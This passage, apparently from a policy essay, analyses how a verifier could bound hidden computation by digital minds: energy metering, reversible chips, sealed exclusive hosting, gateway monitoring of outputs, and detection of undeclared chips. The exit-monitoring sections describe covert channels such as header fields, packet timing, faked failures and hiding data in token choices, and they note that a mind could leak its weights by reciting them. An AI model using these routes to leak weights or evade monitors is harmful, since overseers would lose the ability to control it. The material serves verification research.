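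The assumption about how much energy undeclared work uses raises a different problem. The floor of 0.51 picojoules came from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing, so real work should use more. Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, on real text with most of its arithmetic compressed to 8-bit integers. The more efficient of two configurations used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. The researchers call the resulting bound a conditional case study and don't claim that all useful computation uses this much energy.

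A hidden mind might be a language model, in which case the measurement is relevant. It might also be a brain emulation, and nobody knows how little energy running one could take. A verifier could measure existing emulators and assume that a hidden one would use at least as much energy, but that assumption would fail as soon as somebody wrote a more efficient program.

Knowing the number format of the undeclared work would help less for minds than for arms control. If that work has to use 16-bit numbers, the bound without any rerun falls from 1.16 to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues find this assumption reasonable for detecting secret training of a leading AI model, since 8-bit training would probably not produce the capability a violator wants. But minds may need less precision. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, note that 4-bit operations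 are in line with existing estimates of the precision of the human brain.

The restriction on overhead is easier to defend. The range of 41.2 watts includes the case of a chip on which no program has started, which can't apply to a chip that works through the whole period. Even with this restriction, overhead makes up about 70 percent of the final bound. If a trusted on-site sensor reported overhead directly, the bound would halve to 0.030.

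### From one chip to a building

All these values come from one chip model, on one cluster with one driver version. Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chip's own counter, whereas a real verifier would use a meter on the power supply. That meter's readings would also include the energy used for cooling and lost in converting the current, which would widen the range of overhead and raise the bound. Letting the voltage vary, as a host could, would do the same.

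They give no bound for a whole facility, where many chips share power and cooling and the host decides how to divide the declared work among them and which formats to use. How to make the calculation precise in this setting is an open question.

The earlier site had 1,000 chips, each running at an A100's speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the bounds simply added up, a slack of 1.16 machines per chip would leave room for about 360 undeclared minds, and a slack of 0.059 would leave room for about 18. On Carlsmith's low estimate of 10¹³ operations a second for one mind, a single chip with a slack of 0.059 would have room for almost two. The comparison is rough, because Carlsmith counted floating-point operations and the first bound counts 8-bit integer operations, which may do less useful work.

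In the example, receipts covered 89 percent of the site's capacity. A meter with a confirmed number format would not reduce the slack there, because the capacity cap is already much lower than the energy cap. With all four conditions from the table, the energy cap would be the lower of the two, at about 0.057 machines per chip. An energy meter is therefore useful mainly to a verifier who already knows a lot about the declared work.

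Unlike a count of the listed chips' capacity, an energy meter can register a chip that the host left off its list, if the chip draws on the same supply. But the capacity cap doesn't limit an undeclared machine, so only the energy cap applies. For an A100 at full declared use, that cap allows 2.39 machines, if the unlisted chip uses the same energy for the same work and its idle power is ignored.

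### The physical floor

The floor of 0.51 picojoules is a measurement of one product, and better engineering could lower it. A verifier would prefer a floor that follows from the laws of physics. There is one for a particular kind of step. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit of information must give off heat of at least

kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. As TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* notes, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

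One of the A100's lowest-energy 16-bit operations uses as much energy as erasing about 380 million bits at Landauer's limit, though it requires far fewer erasures. Ho and colleagues estimate that an efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for a 4-bit operation. They also note that a transistor needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy to store a bit reliably, and that charging the wires between transistors now probably takes more energy than switching the transistors.

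Taking these costs into account, they estimate that chips of the present kind could reach at most 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. At the A100's minimum energy per operation, a mind performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would draw 510 watts. At the estimated limit, it would draw about a fifth of a watt, if 4-bit operations are good enough for a mind. A verifier who cannot determine a chip's overhead to within 41 watts could not detect such a small draw.

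### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only when information is lost. The AND gate, a common circuit, outputs 1 only if both of its input bits are 1. An output of 0 could come from three different inputs, and the gate does not preserve which one it received. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) states that a computer can avoid the limit only by performing steps whose inputs it could reconstruct from their outputs, on circuits that recover their energy.

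A machine that never discards anything soon fills its memory with intermediate results. Works in Progress describes a solution that the physicist Charles Bennett found in 1973. The machine computes forward, copies the answer, and then runs the computation backward to clear its memory.

Suppose the toy mind's machine writes each new level of distress into an empty slot. After inputs of +10, −20 and +15, its slots contain 50, 60, 40 and 55. It copies the 55 elsewhere, then works out 40 + 15 again and subtracts the result from the last slot, which leaves zero. It clears the 40 and the 60 in the same way. Only the starting value of 50 is left in the slots, and the machine never discarded a value it could not have recovered.

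Because of Bennett's method, Landauer's limit sets no minimum on the energy of a whole computation. The limit applies only to what the machine eventually erases, such as an old answer. The machine also needs more steps and memory than an ordinary machine. A regulator would face the new question of whether the backward pass is itself thinking, since the machine goes through the same levels of distress in reverse order.

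### What cheaper operations do to the bound

The energy per undeclared operation, r_floor, is in the denominator of both s and b. If r_floor falls while the uncertainty in the declared work and the overhead stays the same, the same unexplained joules can power more hidden operations. The table shows the formula's results for the A100 when only r_floor changes.

| Cost of an undeclared operation | Bound with a meter and a confirmed format | Bound with all four conditions |
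|---|---|---|
| As measured | 1.16 | 0.059 |
| 30 percent lower | 1.35 | 0.084 |
| One tenth | 2.00 | 0.54 |
| One hundredth | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A figure of 2.00 means that the energy cap no longer has any effect, and only the chip's capacity limits the undeclared work. A small energy saving weakens the bound with all four conditions the most, because that bound depends almost entirely on energy. If the energy needed for the declared work fell at the same rate, s would not change, and b would grow only if overhead fell more slowly.

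Even ordinary progress in efficiency matters when hardware might be hidden behind the meter. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts Nvidia's H100 at up to 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations a second per watt, or about 0.7 picojoules each. Efficiency has doubled every two years. If that pace continues, a minimum energy per operation fixed by treaty today would be 32 times too high in ten years. Hidden sites would also become harder to find by their heat and electricity use.

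Reversible hardware could break the link between energy and operations more thoroughly. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for designing reversible circuits, explains that a chip can reuse the energy stored in a circuit only by guiding the charge back out along a conducting path, and that no such path exists unless the circuit also undoes its computation. A chip that erases information therefore loses the whole switching energy, which is about a million times Landauer's minimum. Chip designers often overlook this and assume that Landauer's limit is irrelevant to them because it is so much smaller than the switching energy.

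The usual design is adiabatic, which means that the voltage rises and falls gradually instead of jumping. According to *RENESIS*, the energy used per operation falls roughly in proportion to the chip's speed. A chip running at a tenth of its speed uses about a tenth as much energy per operation, so it draws about a hundredth of the power. Ten such chips would do as much work in a day as one at full speed, using about a tenth of the electricity. The owner can keep reducing the energy by adding chips and running them more slowly, until leakage and other losses dominate. A verifier would then learn more from counting the chips than from measuring their electricity use.

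The designs suit repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy, and brain emulation may well be work of that kind.

### Recent reversible chips

The most advanced example is Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing. In August 2025 it used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip performing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Vaire's Michael Frank, who built reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s, says it is the first physical chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that swings back and forth like a pendulum. He says neither saves much energy without the other.

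The saving was smaller than Vaire had suggested a few months earlier, when Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company expected its components to halve the electricity that many computations use. Nobody had yet independently verified that claim. The chip also did very little. Hannah Earley, Vaire's co-founder, told eeNews Europe that the team had concentrated on the power supply and kept the logic simple, with circuits that add numbers or move them along a row.

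Outside engineers think a practical reversible chip is some way off. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful one than anyone before it, but still had a challenge ahead. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University pointed out that the chips are slow, and that packing more of them together to compensate raises the cost. Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, according to FirstPrinciples. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) still described Vaire as having a promising component, with more demonstrations to come.

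A 30 percent energy saving would be tolerable for an energy meter on an A100, as the table shows. A chip 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones, the upper end of the theoretical estimates that FirstPrinciples mentions, would make the meter useless.

Some laboratory proposals come closer to Landauer's limit but need extreme cold. Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, proposes reversible logic that uses the spins of single electrons. He calculates that each gate would dissipate about 100 times the limit at 4 degrees above absolute zero, using losses assumed for an existing device, and thinks a better device could go below the limit. Physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem estimate that a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor can store a bit using about five times the limit, also near 4 degrees. TechRadar reports that this figure comes from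 simulations based on measurements and that one of the paper's three reviewers opposed publication.

Landauer's limit falls in proportion to temperature. But even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to room temperature, so erasing a bit in the cold takes at least as much total energy as the limit at room temperature. Only reversible logic can use less, and a verifier whose meter covers the refrigerator would record the energy used to keep that logic cold.

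## Hosting a mind in only one place

Receipts, memory challenges and power meters limit how much computation can be hidden on a known machine, but a mind may also run on a machine that nobody has metered. If the mind could run at only one site, the verifier would only need to account for all the computation at that site to cover all the computation of the mind.

Exclusive hosting means that a mind's state can run only on specified hardware under specified conditions. The state must be sealed so that only that hardware can read it, and no usable copy may exist anywhere else. The site must also have a watched exit, meaning that nothing leaves except through a channel the verifier monitors.

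A host can meet any of these requirements and fail the others. A seal makes a stolen disk useless to the thief, but the owner may still have an unsealed copy from last year. A mind with no copy elsewhere today may send one out tomorrow if nobody watches the exit, and watching achieves little if a copy left before the watching began. Together, the requirements support an argument by induction that if no usable copy exists outside on the first day, and nothing that would make one gets out on any later day, then none exists outside afterward. The verifier can check the exit every day, but the claim about the first day is harder to check because it depends on everything that happened earlier.

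### What a seal guarantees

To seal a mind's state, the chip encrypts it under a key that never leaves the chip. The chip typically computes the key from a secret in its fuses and the measurement of the software it has loaded:

k = H(secret ∥ measurement)

Only the same chip running the same software can derive the same key. If the toy mind ends the day at a distress level of 55, the chip encrypts that value and writes it to disk, and no other machine can decrypt it. If the host loads a modified program on the same chip, the measurement changes and the chip derives a different key, which can't decrypt the file. Sealing therefore keeps the state from the wrong software even if nobody is checking, while attestation only shows an outsider which software is running.

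A seal alone doesn't stop the host from reusing an old file. The host could give the chip yesterday's file, and the toy mind would resume from 50 and repeat the day with different inputs. Both runs would happen on the named chip under approved software. The software can prevent this by writing the current value of the chip's one-way counter into each sealed file and rejecting any file with an old value.

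No counter can reveal copies made before the sealing. Anyone who can read ordinary data can copy it without changing the original. The chip, the sealed file and the attestation are therefore the same whether or not the owner kept a copy, so testing them can't reveal one. Watching the owner delete one copy doesn't rule out others.

An outside copy can stay in sync with the hosted mind without receiving anything from the site. If it gets the same three inputs as the toy mind, it also ends the day at 55, and whoever sent those inputs to the site can also send them to the copy. This could go on for years while monitoring of the site's exit showed nothing unusual.

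One way to avoid this problem is to create the mind inside the sealed chip. If approved software grows the mind from random numbers generated there, and its state never leaves in readable form, no earlier copy exists. A brain emulation cannot start this way because its data come from a scanner. The verifier would have to trust the scanner to encrypt all the data at the source, and if the brain survived, someone could scan it again.

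### What quantum physics could add

Quantum information behaves differently. In 1982 William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof uses the fact that quantum operations are linear, meaning that what a device does to a sum of states is the sum of what it does to each one. Suppose a device copies the states 0 and 1 correctly:

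|0⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩

If a device that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ receives the sum |0⟩ + |1⟩ (leaving out a constant factor), linearity forces it to produce |0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩. Two copies of the sum would be (|0⟩ + |1⟩)(|0⟩ + |1⟩), which also contains the terms |0⟩|1⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩, so the device fails to copy the sum.

In 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed using this principle to protect software. Under quantum copy protection, a vendor encodes a program in a quantum state. The holder can use the state to run the program but cannot turn it into two states that both run the program. Cryptographers have since designed schemes for some kinds of function, often under strong or idealised assumptions. No scheme can protect a function that a user can work out from its inputs and outputs, because the user can write the function down.

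None of this protects a mind stored as ordinary data. Each bit of such a mind is definitely 0 or 1, and the device in the proof copies those two states perfectly. Converting the mind to a quantum state later would leave the same doubt as sealing it, since someone may have copied the bits first. Copy protection would also have to cover the mind's working memory as well as its program, because each step of thinking produces the mind's next state, and the host could copy that state if it came out as ordinary data. The whole working memory would have to stay quantum for as long as the mind lived. For a state of one terabyte, that means about 8 × 10¹² error-corrected quantum bits, far more than any existing machine has.

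### Watching the exit

A data centre's external connections can be monitored with ordinary equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway that applies Cankaya's method to every cable between the data centre and the outside world, recording hashes of the traffic for later spot checks.

Even if an internet packet's contents are hashed, a sender could hide a message in header fields that can hold almost any value, such as port numbers and starting sequence numbers. The gateway overwrites these fields with random values. Whoever chose those values could use them to signal, so the owner's device and the verifier's device each commit to a number, then both reveal their numbers. The gateway combines the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the owner picks 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is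 1101. The result is random as long as either side chose at random. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets can carry a message too.

Small gaps remain. An owner can fake a hardware failure partway through an answer, and the point where the answer stops can convey up to 13 bits of information. At a normal failure rate for 200,000 chips, this adds up to about 1,000 bits a day.

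The answers themselves are a much larger channel. A language model picks each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random. A verifier who knows the starting value of the random number generator can rerun the model and check the choices, but rounding differences between runs leave some uncertainty. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measured how much data an attacker could hide within that uncertainty. On the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, their method reduced the amount to less than 0.5 percent of what the text could otherwise carry. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

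The gateway's designers calculate that at roughly 0.1 bits per token, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could still leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They treat this as a worst case and expect exact reruns to prevent most of the leakage. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that common software for running language models already gives repeatable results if the verifier has the right details of the original run.

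### Bounding what the verifier cannot explain

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes limiting this leftover information. All traffic from the owner's machines passes through a device that records commitments to it. From time to time the verifier picks an output at random, and the owner must show that a computation that obeys the rules predicts that output well from the recorded inputs. The recomputation can take place in an enclosure that either side controls, or the owner can give a zero-knowledge proof.

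Information theory supplies a natural measure. If the permitted computation gives the i-th token a probability qᵢ, then the information it leaves unexplained is

B = Σ log₂(1/qᵢ)

A token predicted with probability 0.99 adds about 0.014 bits to B, and one predicted with probability 0.5 adds one bit. A token chosen uniformly at random from a vocabulary of about 152,000 adds about 17 bits. Hiding a long message raises B because the sender has to choose tokens to which the permitted computation assigns low probability.

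For a mind that only talks, B would be tiny. If it spoke 200 tokens a minute nonstop for a year, it could hide about 1.3 megabytes at 0.1 bits per token.

A lot of information can leave even when B is small. Rinberg and colleagues note that their method offers no defence if a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. A digital mind might do this deliberately. If it recites its own memories, a rerun of the declared computation predicts every word, so B is zero even though the state has left in the output. Exclusive hosting therefore also needs a limit on total output. Rinberg and colleagues report that Anthropic already limits uploads from its servers to make its models slow to steal.

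At 17 bits per token and 200 tokens per minute, a mind would take about 4,500 years to speak one terabyte. A mind that thought and talked a thousand times faster would take about four and a half years. A cap on total output could therefore leave room for ordinary conversation, but it would restrict a fast mind that wanted to publish a great deal.

### Hidden work that needs no output

The gateway's designers write that their tap prevents the results of hidden work from being exported, but does not directly prevent the work itself. This may be good enough for most AI treaties, because a state that secretly trains a model wants to use it, and the training is largely wasted if the model can't leave the data centre. The designers see hidden work whose result fits into a very small signal as the remaining risk.

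A mind can break a ban on creating and abusing beings inside itself without sending anything out, because the harm is complete once the computation has run. Suppose the toy mind sends out one word each evening, "well" if its distress is below 60 and "unwell" otherwise. It ends the day at 55 and sends "well." Meanwhile, on spare hardware at the same site, a second mind's distress goes through 50, 70, 90 and 80, and that mind never sends anything. The verifier reruns the declared day, gets the same word and finds nothing unexplained.

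The table compares several rules by how much data a violator has to get out of the site. The last two columns use leak rates of 40 million bits a second, which is the worst case, and 1,000 bits a day, which is what would remain if engineers closed every channel except faked failures.

| Rule | What has to leave | Time at the worst-case leak | Time at 1,000 bits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not secretly train a one-terabyte AI model | The model, 8 × 10¹² bits | 2.3 days | 22 million years |
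| Do not send out a copy of a 10,000-terabyte mind | The mind's state, 8 × 10¹⁶ bits | 63 years | 220 billion years |
| Do not secretly break a certain code | The key, 256 bits | Less than a second | 6 hours |
| Do not run a second copy of yourself at the site | Nothing | – | – |
| Do not let distress rise above 80 | Nothing | – | – |
| Do not create and abuse inner beings | Nothing | – | – |

Reducing the leak adds safety for the rules about trained models and exported minds. It adds less for the rule about codes, where the valuable result is small, and none for the last three rules.

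One objection is that people rarely commit crimes from which they gain nothing, and the watched exit does remove some motives. In Arbital's example, a machine models Fred in harmful detail to make better predictions. If the machine declares a crude model but secretly uses a detailed one, its predictions will sometimes differ from the crude model's, and a rerun will expose the difference. If a mind's hidden work influences its declared thinking, it has the same problem, because the declared starting state and inputs no longer lead to the thoughts it had. To go undetected, the hidden work has to stay cut off from everything the verifier reruns.

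This leaves violators who want the act for its own sake, such as a host who enjoys cruelty, and those who carelessly cause harm in work they never use. No one knows how common they would be. Arbital's worry about subprograms that turn out to be people suggests that carelessness could matter more than cruelty.

Some rules about inner work may be checkable in another way. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* defines a structural property that, it argues, ordinary use of a finished AI model has and frontier training necessarily lacks. A verifier could then check for frontier training without seeing confidential information. Checking a ban on abusing inner beings this way would require a property that harmless computation has and the simulation of a suffering being lacks. It is hard to see what that property could be, since such a being might be small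 enough to live on one chip and might run on the same program as a happy one.

To check rules about inner events, the verifier must still account for spare capacity. The 1,000-chip site described earlier had room for about 34 undeclared minds on Carlsmith's central estimate, and a perfect tap on its outgoing cables would not lower that number. Taps on the cables between servers might catch hidden work spread across many servers, but not a mind that fits on one. Exclusive hosting still helps, because the verifier needs to do this accounting at only one site.

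### One host for everything

Around 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, discussed the idea of a single system that would underlie all computation. He called it a Sysop, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. In *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blogger recalls an early talk in which Yudkowsky proposed a superintelligence with absolute control that would enforce safety and prevent rogue AIs.

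The Sysop scenario is the extreme case of exclusive hosting. Nothing can run except on the Sysop, so every mind has the same host and no second machine exists. The Sysop therefore runs every event in U, the set of events subject to the rule. It doesn't need compliance proofs from the minds it hosts, because it can refuse to carry out a forbidden step.

Coverage would be complete for every mind except the Sysop, and others would have to rely on its own word that its computation complies. The Sysop has to predict its clients to protect them. Arbital's example of Fred is especially relevant here, because a prediction detailed enough to be a person would exist inside the one mind that no other system hosts.

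Contemporaries raised other objections on a mailing list. Jim Fehlinger asked what would happen if the Sysop changed in some unforeseen way over an eternity in which its clients still depended on it. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, answered that the Sysop would be a "Friendly" superintelligence, one with benevolent goals, that held the role because it had decided the arrangement was best, not because anyone had programmed it to. He thought only a totally implausible catastrophe could break the arrangement. Under that answer, clients must trust the host's character, which a verifier of compliance proofs is trying to avoid. Another participant, in *Re: Sysop yet again*, questioned the assumption that people would value eliminating risk above everything they would have to give up for it.

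In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky later imagined a less permanent arrangement, in which a superintelligence sets up better rules, fades into the background like a law of nature, and vanishes when it is no longer needed. He added that he could not program this picture directly into such a system. A host that vanished would stop checking for forbidden runs, so the arrangement would work only if the better rules made those runs physically impossible.

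### What a hosted mind depends on

An ordinary host is less powerful than a Sysop, but a mind that lives in one place still depends on it to keep running. The host can cut the power, and nobody can start the mind elsewhere, because exclusive hosting rules out the backups that protect ordinary programs. A sealed backup is no help if the only chip that can read it fails. The gateway's designers cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 models, where 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a mind on ten chips would be interrupted about every seven months. Most interruptions don't destroy a chip, but over centuries the mind would probably lose the one that held its key.

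To guard against this, the chip could split its key into shares when it first seals the mind, so that any three of five custodians could rebuild the key. The verifier would then have to account for every machine on which the custodians could revive the mind. The mind would depend on the custodians as well as on the host.

A mind also needs its host's help to move. The old chip would check the new chip's attestation, send it the encrypted state, and then erase its own copy and key. Bostrom and Shulman think such a move can count as survival and needn't be morally objectionable if the mind consents. If the old chip keeps its copy, the transfer creates a second mind. If the host refuses to start the transfer, the mind is trapped, because the exit monitoring that reassures the verifier also keeps the mind from leaving on its own. A law could require hosts to release any mind that asks to move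 to another approved site, though someone would have to check that the host passed the request on.

The seal protects the mind from thieves, because a thief who can't read the state can't run the mind. Bostrom and Shulman point out that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping.

A change of host is harder to guard against, since hosts can go bankrupt, sell their hardware or lose a war. Bostrom and Shulman note that an attacker who replaces a population of digital minds and leaves the hardware intact takes over the population's production, whereas massacring a human population destroys production. The seal stops a new owner from loading a program that reads or alters the mind, but the owner can still erase the mind and install another.

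Even a well-meaning host will need to update its software, and each update changes the measurement and therefore the key. Someone must be able to authorize resealing the mind under the new software, and whoever can do that can also approve software that reads the mind. The designers could require signatures from the host, the verifier and the mind, so that a new owner could not act alone. The owner could still switch the mind off and refuse to restart it until the other two agreed to sign.

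## Finding machines that were never declared

No check at a mind's declared site can show whether a copy is running elsewhere, for example on a machine in a rented garage.

The verifier needs a different kind of evidence about the garage. At a known machine it measures a finite capacity, subtracts the declared work and gets a bound on what remains. For a machine that isn't on the list, it has nothing to subtract from. It can only search for signs that a hidden machine would probably leave, such as purchase records, heat or a talkative employee, and become more confident if it finds none. Suppose it believed beforehand that a hidden machine existed with probability p, and its search would find one with probability d. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

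p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 0.1, a search that finds nothing lowers it to about 0.011 when d = 0.9, but only to about 0.082 when d = 0.2. Because d is lower for smaller machines, the search is less useful for finding them.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for more than 50 years. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check it. A declaration is correct if everything it lists exists as described, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Completeness is the nuclear counterpart of coverage.

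The agency also had to decide how much missing material matters. It defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about the time needed to turn the material into a weapon, which is a month for separated plutonium and a year for low-enriched uranium. This can be difficult even at a declared plant. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

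For years the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared reactor fuel and found it where Iraq said it was. After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, where inspectors had been checking the fuel, but in buildings they had no routine right to enter. Other work took place at sites that Iraq had never declared. One method separated uranium isotopes with giant electromagnets. Western analysts considered this method obsolete and weren't looking for it. A defector described the equipment, and inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away.

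In 1997 the IAEA's governing board responded by approving the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their existing ones. A state that accepts it declares much more, including its uranium mines, the factories that make enrichment equipment, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting, which was the situation at Tuwaitha. They can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for particles left by enrichment and reprocessing, which are hard to clean away.

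In its annual findings, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful use if the protocol is in force there and the agency has finished its evaluation. For a state with only the older agreement, it draws this conclusion about the declared material alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that even with wider powers, the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

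South Africa shows how much work it can take to check a first declaration. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its enriched uranium, and inspectors used years of operating records to estimate how much its plants should have produced. In 1993 the government disclosed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. Inspectors could reconstruct this history because an enrichment plant keeps records and leaves depleted uranium behind. Copying a digital mind need not leave records or physical waste, and a chip that ran a forbidden program last month carries no residue that inspectors could analyse.

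### Registering chips

Proposals for AI treaties mostly depend on tracking hardware. Scher and Thiergart prefer to follow chips through the supply chain rather than rely on detecting secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a violator might be able to train a model across several small data centres instead of one large one. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction.

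*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips networked to work together count as one cluster, and the limit also applies to their combined memory.

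Within 120 days, each state would submit a register listing the location, type and quantity of the chips in its larger clusters, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, so that nobody could report a chip as scrap and repair it later.

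In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Three of them set a processing speed above which a site needs monitoring or a licence. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s is the strictest, and the other two are 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for one mind, each unmonitored site could run up to 16, 100 and 1,000 minds under these limits, respectively.

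A register lists only the chips that somebody reports or finds. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They take that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They suggest that officials watch repair shops and resale networks as well as sales records.

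### What a hidden data centre gives away

Large data centres are hard to hide. The table gives the power draw and outward signs of hidden clusters of different sizes, and the time by which Scher and colleagues expect their treaty's authorities to have registered clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Outward signs | Registered by | Minds at 10¹⁵ operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
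| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | Day 1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Day 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning on a 12-metre container | Day 100 | 100 |
| 16 | About 16 kW | Little visible from outside | Year 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.7 kW | None | Never | 1 |

Satellite images can reveal a 10-megawatt data centre because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that such a site fits on about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

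Electricity records have a similar limit. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated warehouses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much electricity as a cluster of 100 chips.

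Owners can also hide physical signs, but doing so creates other evidence. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which satellites might miss. Few companies know how to build one, so the owner would have to involve people who could reveal it. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work are all more effective when more people know about a project. Hundreds of people contributed to each of several well-known AI models, and many others build and maintain the data centres. But a state could restrict a secret project to a small group that it watches closely, and AI may reduce the number of people the project needs.

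Governments can use satellites and spies to monitor another state without its permission. Harack and colleagues expect these methods to show only the state's broad activities, such as its investment in computing and power, and they rely on its cooperation for more detail.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as violations require less hardware. They consider facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but they can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

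### A mind on one chip

An H100 performs almost exactly as many operations per second as Carlsmith's central estimate for a mind. On his low estimate, one chip could run about a hundred minds, and on his high estimate, one mind would need about a hundred chips. The methods for detecting data centres work well at 10,000 chips, so even on the high estimate, a machine running a single mind would be a hundred times smaller than the data centres they are suited to.

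Scher and colleagues rate 11 methods for locating chips, including reporting requirements, inspections, satellite images and black-market monitoring, but rate none of them as useful for finding a single chip. They can accept this because a small cluster is too slow for the violation they want to prevent. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take two years to do the amount of training the treaty prohibits, and a single H100 would take about 32 years. The delay gives inspectors time and makes the violation less attractive, whereas running one suffering mind on a single chip breaks a rule against suffering immediately.

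Minds that need a lot of memory might be easier to find. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so a mind with a one-terabyte state would need 13 of them, which is still below the treaty's limit. Izhikevich's 10,000 terabytes of synapses would fill the fast memory of 125,000 chips, and a site that large would be hard to hide. However, the owner could keep most of the state on a few hundred large disks and run the mind much more slowly. Memory requirements would therefore mainly help in finding faithful emulations that run at full speed, and would be of little help in finding a compact artificial mind.

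Cheaper hardware increases the number of places a verifier has to check. Finding every site of 10,000 chips means examining perhaps a thousand data centres, plus any other buildings that look like them from above. A site of 100 chips could be in any of tens of thousands of data centres or millions of other commercial buildings. One chip draws 700 watts, so it could run in almost any home. The United States has more than 140 million homes. Inspectors who searched 10,000 a day would need about 38 years to visit each one once, and in that time somebody could move the chip to a home the inspectors had already searched.

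Most people currently can't afford such a chip. If the cost of a given amount of computing halves every two and a half years, a $30,000 chip's worth will cost about $1,900 in ten years, roughly the price of a good laptop. Every home will then be a possible location, so the number of locations will have stopped growing, but the number of machines in them will keep rising.

The same problem appears if the verifier looks at the total stock of hardware. Suppose the world's computers can perform S operations a second, the verifier has accounted for a fraction f of them, and one mind needs c operations a second. The remaining hardware has room for

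(1 − f)S / c

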